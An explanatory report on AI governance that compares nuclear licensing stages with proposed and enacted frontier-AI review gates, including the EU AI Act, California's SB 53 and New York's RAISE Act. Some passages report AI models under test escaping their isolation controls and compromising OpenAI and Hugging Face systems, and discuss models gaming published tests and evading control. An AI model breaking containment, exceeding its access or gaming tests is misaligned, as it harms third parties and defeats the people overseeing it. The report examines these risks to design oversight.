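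An October 2026 NRC rule also lets a commercial applicant with a new reactor design draw on evidence from the Department of Energy's or Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor of that design. The NRC still makes its own judgement about the commercial plant.

A single early approval usually works best when engineers have already built something very similar and expect few changes. If they are still learning how to build the system, they need a second decision once they know how.

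### Britain's smaller steps

British nuclear regulation has more stages. A company prepares separate safety reports before construction, commissioning (when it tests the plant's systems) and routine operation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can set hold points between and within these stages, such as the first pour of safety-related concrete or the first delivery of fuel. The company must stop at each hold point until the regulator agrees that it can continue.

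The regulator can also assess a design before a company chooses a site, in a process called Generic Design Assessment. TerraPower's Natrium reactor entered this process in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). A company can therefore get an early opinion on a reactor's general design, but several decisions about the actual plant still follow.

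### From reactors to models

The table shows the nearest AI equivalents. A construction permit resembles permission for a large training run, because in both cases the reviewer assesses a plan before there is a finished system.

| Nuclear stage | Nearest stage in AI | What a reviewer could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Approval of a computing cluster | Whether the developer can keep weights secure there |
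| Construction permit | Permission for a training run | Whether the plans for training, security and testing are good enough to start |
| Fuel loading and low-power tests | Early testing and limited internal deployment | How the real model behaves under tight restrictions |
| Full operating licence | Public release | Whether the model and its safeguards are fit for outside users |

A combined licence for AI would approve training and release together, provided the finished model passed tests the regulator had chosen before training. Developers would like the certainty, but the regulator would have to know in advance which test results would show that the model was safe.

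The biggest problem with the comparison is that there is no clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. At Vogtle, faulty cables could not cause a nuclear accident while the reactor had no fuel in it. Fuel loading is a visible event, so the NRC can insist on its final check beforehand. A model gains abilities gradually during training, and the developer may discover them only by testing a checkpoint that is already worth stealing. If the developer lets the model run code or use other tools during reinforcement learning or testing, a mistake in the barriers around it could also let it damage outside systems.

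A review before public release most resembles an operating licence, but it comes after all of these risks have begun. Even a review before internal deployment may come after most of the training. The nuclear rule worth copying is to hold the strict review before the hazard begins. For AI, that means attaching conditions to the training run. A regulator could require the developer to secure the weights, isolate its test environments and examine checkpoints at agreed intervals. If a checkpoint showed a specified dangerous ability, training would pause until someone had reviewed it. This approach resembles the British hold points more than either American licence.

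Late refusals are weaker for AI than for nuclear reactors because model weights can be copied. The NRC knows where to find a reactor it has ordered to shut down, but a regulator can't recall stolen weights. A developer could promise to delete the weights after a refusal, much like a plan to restore an unused nuclear site, but that only works if the developer has controlled every copy.

Copying also makes the reviewer's job easier, because exact copies of a model have the same weights. A reviewer can test one copy thoroughly and use the results for all of them, without the worry that one has a flaw like the bad weld that can set a reactor apart from others of the same design. The tools, users and safeguards around each copy will still differ, so the regulator could borrow Part 52's separation of design from site. It would review the model once, then ask a shorter set of questions about each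 risky setting.

### Can anyone write the tests in advance?

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before they build it, using physics tested against decades of experiments. These calculations can still miss an important fault, as Fermi 1's loose liners show, and the NRC's preference for prototypes shows that it knows this. But AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's capabilities from its training plan.

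ITAAC would also be harder to write for a model because they mostly compare a finished plant with its design. An inspector can use a drawing to check whether a cable is in the right place, but nobody specifies what each of a model's weights should be, so there is no equivalent drawing. The regulator could check that the developer followed the approved process, for example that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, but this would not show that the resulting model was safe.

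Some tests could still be set before training. The regulator might set a maximum score on a test of cyberattack skill, or require that red-teamers fail to extract certain information after a given number of hours. Writing these down in advance would stop both sides from changing the threshold once they had seen the results. But even apparently simple criteria caused disputes at Vogtle. The company thought one ITAAC on access barriers required only a check of their layout, while the NRC also wanted proof that they worked. Tests of a model's behaviour leave more room for such disputes, and a developer might train a model to pass a published test without removing the underlying danger. The regulator would also need the power to add tests if a model turned out to have an unexpected ability, which would remove much of the certainty that makes a combined licence attractive.

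Prototype reactors offer a better comparison. Lutz and White explain that they can be the same size as the eventual product, with extra safety features to protect people during testing. The AI equivalent is the full model running with few users, limited tools and close monitoring. Smaller models are more like laboratory experiments. Their results can inform the decision to permit training, but a larger model may have abilities they lack.

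### Reviews that take longer than the model lasts

AI regulators can't simply copy the nuclear procedure and rename its stages, because models change much faster than reactors. Natrium's permit took two years for a reactor that may run for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Even the 180-day target for Vogtle's amendments would be too slow for many model changes, and a developer facing that wait might postpone useful safety fixes as well as risky upgrades.

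A regulator could save time by reusing its findings about things that stay the same from one model to the next, such as a developer's cluster security or its methods for testing checkpoints. It would also need a clear rule about which changes require permission. At Vogtle, edits to the bibliography needed the same formal approval as changes to the reactor until the NRC let the company separate minor changes from important ones. A similar rule for AI could let a developer fix a refusal filter immediately but require a review before the developer gave the model new tools or much more training.

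Two-step licensing fits a new frontier model better than a combined licence. The regulator would first decide whether training can proceed safely, then use tests of the trained model to decide how the company may use it. The second decision may need several parts, because even the earliest internal use can be risky, long before release. Refusal should also be somewhat less wasteful than it was for a reactor, because the developer can use the same chips to train something else, although commercial pressure would remain.

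A combined approval makes more sense for a modest update to a model reviewers already know well. The developer and regulator could agree on the tests before the extra training, and the developer could release the updated model if it passed. Vogtle 4 was easier to inspect than Vogtle 3 because people had just built a similar reactor. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment only as long as the new version was like the old one, and testing for unexpected abilities would be the way to find out.

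## Who has proposed gates for frontier AI, and where do they put them?

Academics, campaigners and a Californian state senator wrote most of the detailed early proposals in 2024, and nearly all of those proposals included some check before training. In June 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published their own plans, which focus on public release. Interest in earlier checks has grown since AI agents evaded their controls and broke into other companies' systems that summer.

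### An aircraft certificate for a model

The most detailed early scheme is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A company would need permission from a new federal agency to train a very large model, and again to deploy it. The author chose aircraft certification because AI developers, like aircraft makers, design a product, spend heavily on a prototype and test it before selling it, and because the FAA had a good safety record. When the paper appeared, US commercial aviation had had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year.

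The author argues from the American national interest, hoping to stop rivals from stealing powerful models but also worrying that slow regulation could cost the US its lead. The process has five phases, and the agency has to approve a document or action before the developer moves on:

1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much computation it expects to use. A model enters the full process if the total for pretraining and fine-tuning exceeds 10^26 FLOP.
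2. **Before training.** The developer applies for a training authorisation.
3. **Training.** The agency monitors the run, and the two sides work out what the finished model will have to prove.
4. **Compliance.** The developer carries out the agreed tests, and the agency checks the results and decides whether to allow deployment.
5. **After deployment.** The developer follows continuing safety and security instructions, and the agency can order a recall.

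The first phase mainly spares the agency from reviewing small projects. No model that existed in August 2024 exceeded the threshold. The agency could still choose to review a model slightly below the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design. A developer could lie about its plans, but the author thinks spending on this scale is hard to hide.

A board of independent machine learning experts and senior agency staff judges the application and also decides at the later gates, so the people who allowed the training would also judge the result. This saves time, but it raises the concern Justice Douglas had about Fermi 1, that officials would want their earlier decision to look sensible.

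### Forecasts that can stop a training run

The application for a training authorisation has five parts. The developer describes the model, including its architecture, training data and planned uses. It gives a timetable showing how much computation each kind of training will take. It forecasts the model's abilities at a series of checkpoints. It sets out its safety measures, which must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one forecast. It shows that its data centres, and any other places where it keeps the weights or the means of accessing them, are secure enough.

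The agency would scrutinise the forecasts most closely, because they determine how much safety and security the run needs. Each forecast comes with a tolerance range. Suppose a developer predicts that halfway through training the model will score 40 to 50% on a test of hacking skill. If the checkpoint scores 47%, training continues. If it scores 65%, the developer has to revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts point to a much more capable model, the developer must also strengthen its protections.

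The board could pause training in extreme cases. The paper's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through its training and is still expected to improve a lot. The board could also pause a run that would probably not have been authorised on the revised forecasts.

According to the paper, these rules encourage accurate forecasts, since developers who forecast too high pay for unnecessary security and those who forecast too low risk a pause. A pause probably costs more than extra security when competitors are close behind, so developers might lean towards high forecasts. But they would also want wide tolerance ranges, because a forecast of 20 to 80% would hardly ever trigger a pause. The agency might have to accept wide ranges for very novel models, which are the ones it understands least. To address this, the paper proposes that developers refine their estimates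 as training goes on.

A checkpoint can also seem less capable than it is before it has been trained to follow instructions, so the paper recommends that developers fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it. It acknowledges that the forecasting methods may still miss abilities that appear suddenly.

### What the model must prove

During training, the agency takes the lead in writing a "certification basis", the list of requirements the model must meet before deployment. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement. FAA requirements can be very specific. For example, a twin-engined airliner that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Unusual designs get extra "special conditions", and the Airbus A380 had 32. For a model that can browse the internet by itself, the paper suggests a special condition requiring it to reliably obey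 the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

Unlike the NRC when it issues a combined licence, the agency could write its requirements after seeing how early checkpoints behaved. A model that passes gets a deployment card stating the conditions under which the company may use it.

The requirements depend on where the company plans to use the model. A model that only trusted employees can use might face fewer rules about biased answers than one open to the public. So internal use needs approval under this scheme but has no separate gate.

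The author doubts that the agency could enforce this. The paper lists five major challenges, the first of which is unsanctioned deployment, "e.g., internally". A company could submit its finished model for approval and quietly let its researchers use it in the meantime. The paper recommends protecting whistleblowers and tracking computation better. Tracking may reveal a large training run, but it is less likely to show whether staff are testing a finished model or using it to write code.

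A good certification basis would also be hard to write, since AI has no theory to match aircraft engineering. The paper warns that very specific requirements can create "an illusion of safety assurance", and suggests that early versions of the basis could rely more on broad principles. That seems sensible, but it would leave the first certificates resting largely on the board's judgement. The paper also allows for a simpler start, with approval required only before release and the training gate added once models become more likely targets for theft.

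### Notice first, permission later

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests building up to a similar system in stages. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would start by requiring companies to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case for each run, covering its expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Outside auditors could assess it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

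The release gate would develop separately. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run tests, and eventually a regulator could decide whether to allow deployment. If the evidence were insufficient, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

Belfield would enforce oversight mainly by controlling access to chips, so that only companies that accepted oversight could assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors could check data centres by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with a secret training run. The scale of frontier training also makes it easier to detect. Belfield estimates that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030 and would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million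 people uses.

The proposal assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge, concentrated computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training over many sites. The proposal also leaves a gap between its two gates. After training, security rules would protect the weights from theft, but the company's own staff could use the model before any regulator had tested it.

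Belfield, writing as an academic, also explores a project in which the US, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together, so participating governments would be reviewing their own work.

### California's bill and ControlAI's licences

California came close to enacting duties that apply before training. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP.

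Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. It then had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and send a copy to the state's attorney general. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent this. The bill banned both use and release if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

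SB 1047 therefore covered internal use more clearly than most of the later proposals. But developers would have judged their own evidence, with no outside review required before a model moved to the next stage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance once a year, and the attorney general could have sued.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A threshold can miss such models, but that is a better reason to add to it than to exempt the largest ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

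ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It proposed separate licences for large data centres, training runs and major new applications of an approved model, with heavier requirements for more powerful systems. A regulator could refuse any of these licences. ControlAI would lose little if a regulator wrongly refused a training run, because it wants fewer such runs. Companies and their customers would lose the run's benefits, though, and the work might move abroad if only one country refused it.

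### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could not approve or block them.

This arrangement suits OpenAI, which would keep the final decision about its own products. OpenAI also wants Congress to turn recent state laws into a federal one, which could spare it from following several slightly different sets of rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) criticises the lack of any power to stop a deployment. Khan also notes that the thresholds and the assessment bodies don't exist yet, so Congress would be creating a duty without knowing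 which models it covered.

One argument for withholding the veto is that officials can misuse it or use it without clear rules. The Institute for Law & AI describes a 2026 White House action against an Anthropic model as a "de facto licensing regime" that arrived abruptly and without a legal framework. A testing body that can only report its findings is less useful to a government that wants to target a particular company, but customers, courts and politicians could still act on its reports.

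Placing the gate before public release is harder to defend. In the blueprint, OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", meaning that AI is helping to build its successors, and called this potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the decade. Most of this work happens inside companies, so a test before public release could come after months of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces both passages from the blueprint in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks the document was much better than expected.

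An incident at OpenAI shows the same gap, because a review tied to public release does not cover internal tests like the ones involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes tests of hacking ability in which the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

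OpenAI has since shown more interest in earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". That would put a check in the middle of training, when the developer already has a model to examine. OpenAI regards a full safety case as a long-term goal, because each new level of ability makes models behave in complex new ways. It is drawing up a framework for these practices itself, which falls short of letting a regulator decide. It has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation gates before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

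### Anthropic's power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let the government stop a dangerous model. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

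These companies would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" describing each release that is materially more capable than earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models and publish its own review. A government agency could then act in four situations:

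- The company has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, ban the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options for lawmakers. In one version, the agency would have to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available in an emergency. In another, it could not act on its own view of the risk. If government testers found a danger that the company and the evaluator had both missed, the agency would have to wait for one of them to revise its assessment.

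The framework does not require companies to get permission before a release. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old, and a company could launch a new model in the meantime. The agency's powers therefore seem to resemble the NRC's order to stop work at the Zimmer plant more than an operating licence. They would be of little use against a model with downloadable weights.

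The framework does not make clear whether an agency could block internal use of a model. Risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones the company offers to outsiders, and must account for the dangers of using them. But the provisions on blocking mention only "deployment" and models "as deployed". An agency could argue that these provisions cover internal use, because the text elsewhere refers to deploying models internally, while a company could reply that the remedies concern products. Lawmakers who want a gate before internal use would have to add one.

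According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for binding rules in an essay published alongside the framework, comparing AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. Anthropic's proposal is closest to the American system for cars, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government can order recalls, but it adds an outside evaluator. It is looser than the rules for new aircraft types and medicines, which American regulators must approve before companies can sell them.

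Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge, since they exempt most start-ups. But Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so the new duties would burden it less than they would a rival starting from nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* makes a different complaint about a bill the company proposed, which would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

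Anthropic's history supports the case for binding gates. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the organisers of a November statement calling the company unsafe cite that decision against it. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business, and one that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful competitor. A legal gate would at least apply to every large developer in the country. The framework only partly fixes this, because each company would still write the safety framework it has to follow and could change it later.

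### Examiners inside the building

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) names no author or organisation, so readers can't check whose interests it serves. It reads like a political platform, with an appeal to national courage near the beginning.

The paper proposes a common scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the scale with national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and publish it within six months.

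Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies and review safeguards while the companies built their models. The paper compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. They would have full access to facilities and models but would stay out of business decisions and content moderation. Being on site would give them a better chance of noticing unapproved internal use, the concern that *Certified Safe* raises.

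The paper is less clear about what happens when an examiner finds a weak safeguard. It calls for examiners to identify and address risks, but gives them no explicit power to halt training or refuse a release. Its firmest requirements apply to AI systems for high-risk military and intelligence missions. These systems would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

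The hazard scale may also be harder to apply than the biosafety levels. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle and can prepare the right room, but the right level for a model could change halfway through training. Examiners who spend years working alongside the same engineers may also come to share their views. Rotating examiners between companies would reduce that risk, but they would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes them useful.

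### Ideas in Congress

Congress has taken up parts of these proposals. In the House, Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering in September whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers could proceed if the secretary didn't ask. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that negotiators also wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

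Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of consumer, civic and AI safety groups wrote to the Senate that month to ask for stronger measures, including compulsory independent audits and standards set by the government. They also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards with continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Continuous testing could catch changes to a model between gates, but lawmakers would still need to decide what a developer must do when its model fails a test.

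The table compares the seven main proposals. The OpenAI row describes its June 2026 blueprint.

| Proposal | Trigger | Position of the gates | Main documents | Who reviews | Can the reviewer say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | More than 10^26 FLOP planned | Before training, with checks during it, and before any deployment | Training application, certification basis, test plan and results | New federal agency with an expert board | Yes, and it can pause training |
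| Belfield | Frontier runs, from about 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Before training and before release | Notice, later a safety case, and test results | Outside auditors, later a regulator | Eventually, at both gates |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Duties before training, before use beyond testing, and before release | Safety protocol and risk assessment | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | No advance veto, but the attorney general could sue |
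| ControlAI | Large data centres, large training runs and major new applications | Before each of these | A licence application for each | A regulator | Yes |
| OpenAI | The "most capable" models, with thresholds still to come | Before public release | Government evaluation | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus high AI revenue or research spending | No fixed gate, but regular reviews and reports at release | Safety framework, risk reports, system cards and outside review | Independent evaluator, then an agency | Not in advance, but an agency or court could block later models or restrict current ones |
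| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels that agencies have yet to define | Continuous review during development, and tests before high-risk military use | Risk assessments and disclosures for military AI | Resident federal examiners | The paper gives no explicit veto |

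## Which reviews does the law already require?

No law now in force requires as much as the stricter of these proposals. The European Union (EU), California and China have binding rules on what a developer must do before it releases a powerful model, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of these rules also cover training and internal use, mostly by requiring the developer to report to a public authority while the work continues.

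### The EU's notice before training

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, says is under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

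Under the European Commission's *Article 52* (the Act's text as of 27 July 2026), a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". A developer that reserves enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP already knows that its model will cross the threshold a tenth of the way through, so the notice could fall due before training starts. The Act's drafters expected developers to know this early. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the duty may apply before training is complete.

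The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer doesn't have to send a safety plan or wait for a reply. It can argue in the notice that the model is unusually safe for its size, but the Commission can reject that argument. If a developer doesn't send a notice, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out.

### Duties during development

The European Union's *Article 55* also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. Developers must report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pretraining run. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, quotes this passage in its *Example Safety and Security Framework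 (Draft)* (2025).

Most large developers meet these duties through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

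A signatory first writes a safety framework, which sets out levels of risk, the safeguards each level needs and a forecast of when its models will reach a higher level than any of them has so far. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of confirming it, the signatory sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

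During development, the signatory runs quick tests at "trigger points" that it chooses. In METR's example, it tests each time effective computation doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. The signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing the model.

The European Commission's Code lets signatories continue developing a model, release it or use it only if they judge its risks acceptable. Read literally, this requires a review before training, before internal deployment and before public release. But the developer writes the criteria, runs the tests and makes the decision. An engineer who thought the company was accepting too much risk could complain to the AI Office, but training would continue in the meantime. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considers the Code's safety and security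 chapter much stricter than current industry practice. The chapter also gives the AI Office a written standard for judging a company later.

### A report that can arrive on release day

The main safety document is the Model Report, which resembles a safety case. It describes the model, gives the test results and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that the AI Office can interpret the scores. Outside evaluators normally take part in the testing, and a developer that did not use them must justify that decision.

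The AI Office must have the report "by the time" the model goes on the EU market, so a developer could send it on the morning of the launch. The developer may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim report with the main reasons for going ahead. The Code includes this delay to make releases easier. Because the Code doesn't give officials a set period to read the report before the public gets the model, the report is disclosure by the definitions used here.

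If a developer deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine the original justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It has up to five business days after confirming the updated report to send it to the AI Office.

### Does the EU cover internal use?

The Act is unclear about internal use. A recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the rules apply to companies that place a model on the market, and a model used only internally may not count as having been placed on the market.

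The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using an unreleased model to answer a company's customer emails would probably count. It is less clear whether using one only to help researchers design its successor would.

*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides. Apollo thinks the Act covers most internal deployment. Once a company connects a model to tools and gives it permissions, the model becomes part of an AI system, and the Act treats a model inside a deployed system as being on the market. Against this, the Act uses the term "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. It also excludes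 research, testing and development before deployment, and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo reads this last exception narrowly, because a company's AI research usually aims at a product. That seems the better reading, but Apollo calls the question open, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

The Code does better than the Act here because it mentions use as well as release. A Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models, and what techniques it plans to use on the model over the next six months. The AI Office would learn a good deal about automated AI research from this. But release triggers the report, so the information may come after months of internal use, and a developer might not have to report at all on a model it decides never to release. The AI Office should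 learn of serious incidents sooner, because signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

For the first year of these rules, the Commission could only talk to developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may run an evaluation when a developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model through an interface, or for the source code.

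The European Commission can also stop a release. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows it to request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In theory the Commission could use this power against a planned launch, but it would need to know about the danger beforehand, and the Model Report may not arrive until launch day. The listed measures don't include halting a training run or internal use. An instruction to reduce a systemic risk might affect either, but a company would probably contest the instruction.

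The AI Office seems in no hurry to use its new powers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal measures if those fail. It may also lack the staff to act faster. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff by 2030. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

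### California's quarterly summaries

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover the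 security of unreleased weights. It applies to all the company's frontier models, so a new training run doesn't require a new filing, and the state may not know a run is under way.

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Leading companies already publish roughly this information in their system cards, but the law now requires it.

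A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The California Legislature's analysis lists this among the bill's main requirements. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure, but lawmakers removed this and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis.

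A quarterly summary would help the state notice a trend, such as companies handing more of their research to AI agents, but it is a poor way to catch a particular dangerous model. A company could start using a model the day after sending one summary and keep using it for three months before sending the next. The office would also have to ask for the tests behind the company's summarized assessment, and SB 53 gives it no power to pause the model in the meantime.

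The framework also has to explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, so one that promised a safety review before internal use and then skipped it could face a penalty. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, and the company can rewrite the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

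*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a law whose practical details are still taking shape. A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were advising California on which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They think the state needs more capacity to test companies' claims, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of them have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in how the law is applied. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which supported the bill.

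Singer and colleagues nevertheless see SB 53 as a good first step, for much the same reason that Buhl and colleagues gave for starting with disclosure. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the government being able to check what companies disclose, and Singer and colleagues find that ability underdeveloped.

### New York's filing that looks like a licence

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole text and removed the ban on unreasonably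 risky releases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendment as "aligning" the act with California's law.

The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk and its requirements for a published framework, a report at release and a summary every three months of risk from internal use. New York is slightly stricter on some details. A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it can just announce one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

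One section provides that, from January, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. "Develop" would include training. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Although the section resembles a licensing law, a developer that files accurate details and pays complies with it, however dangerous its next model might be. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

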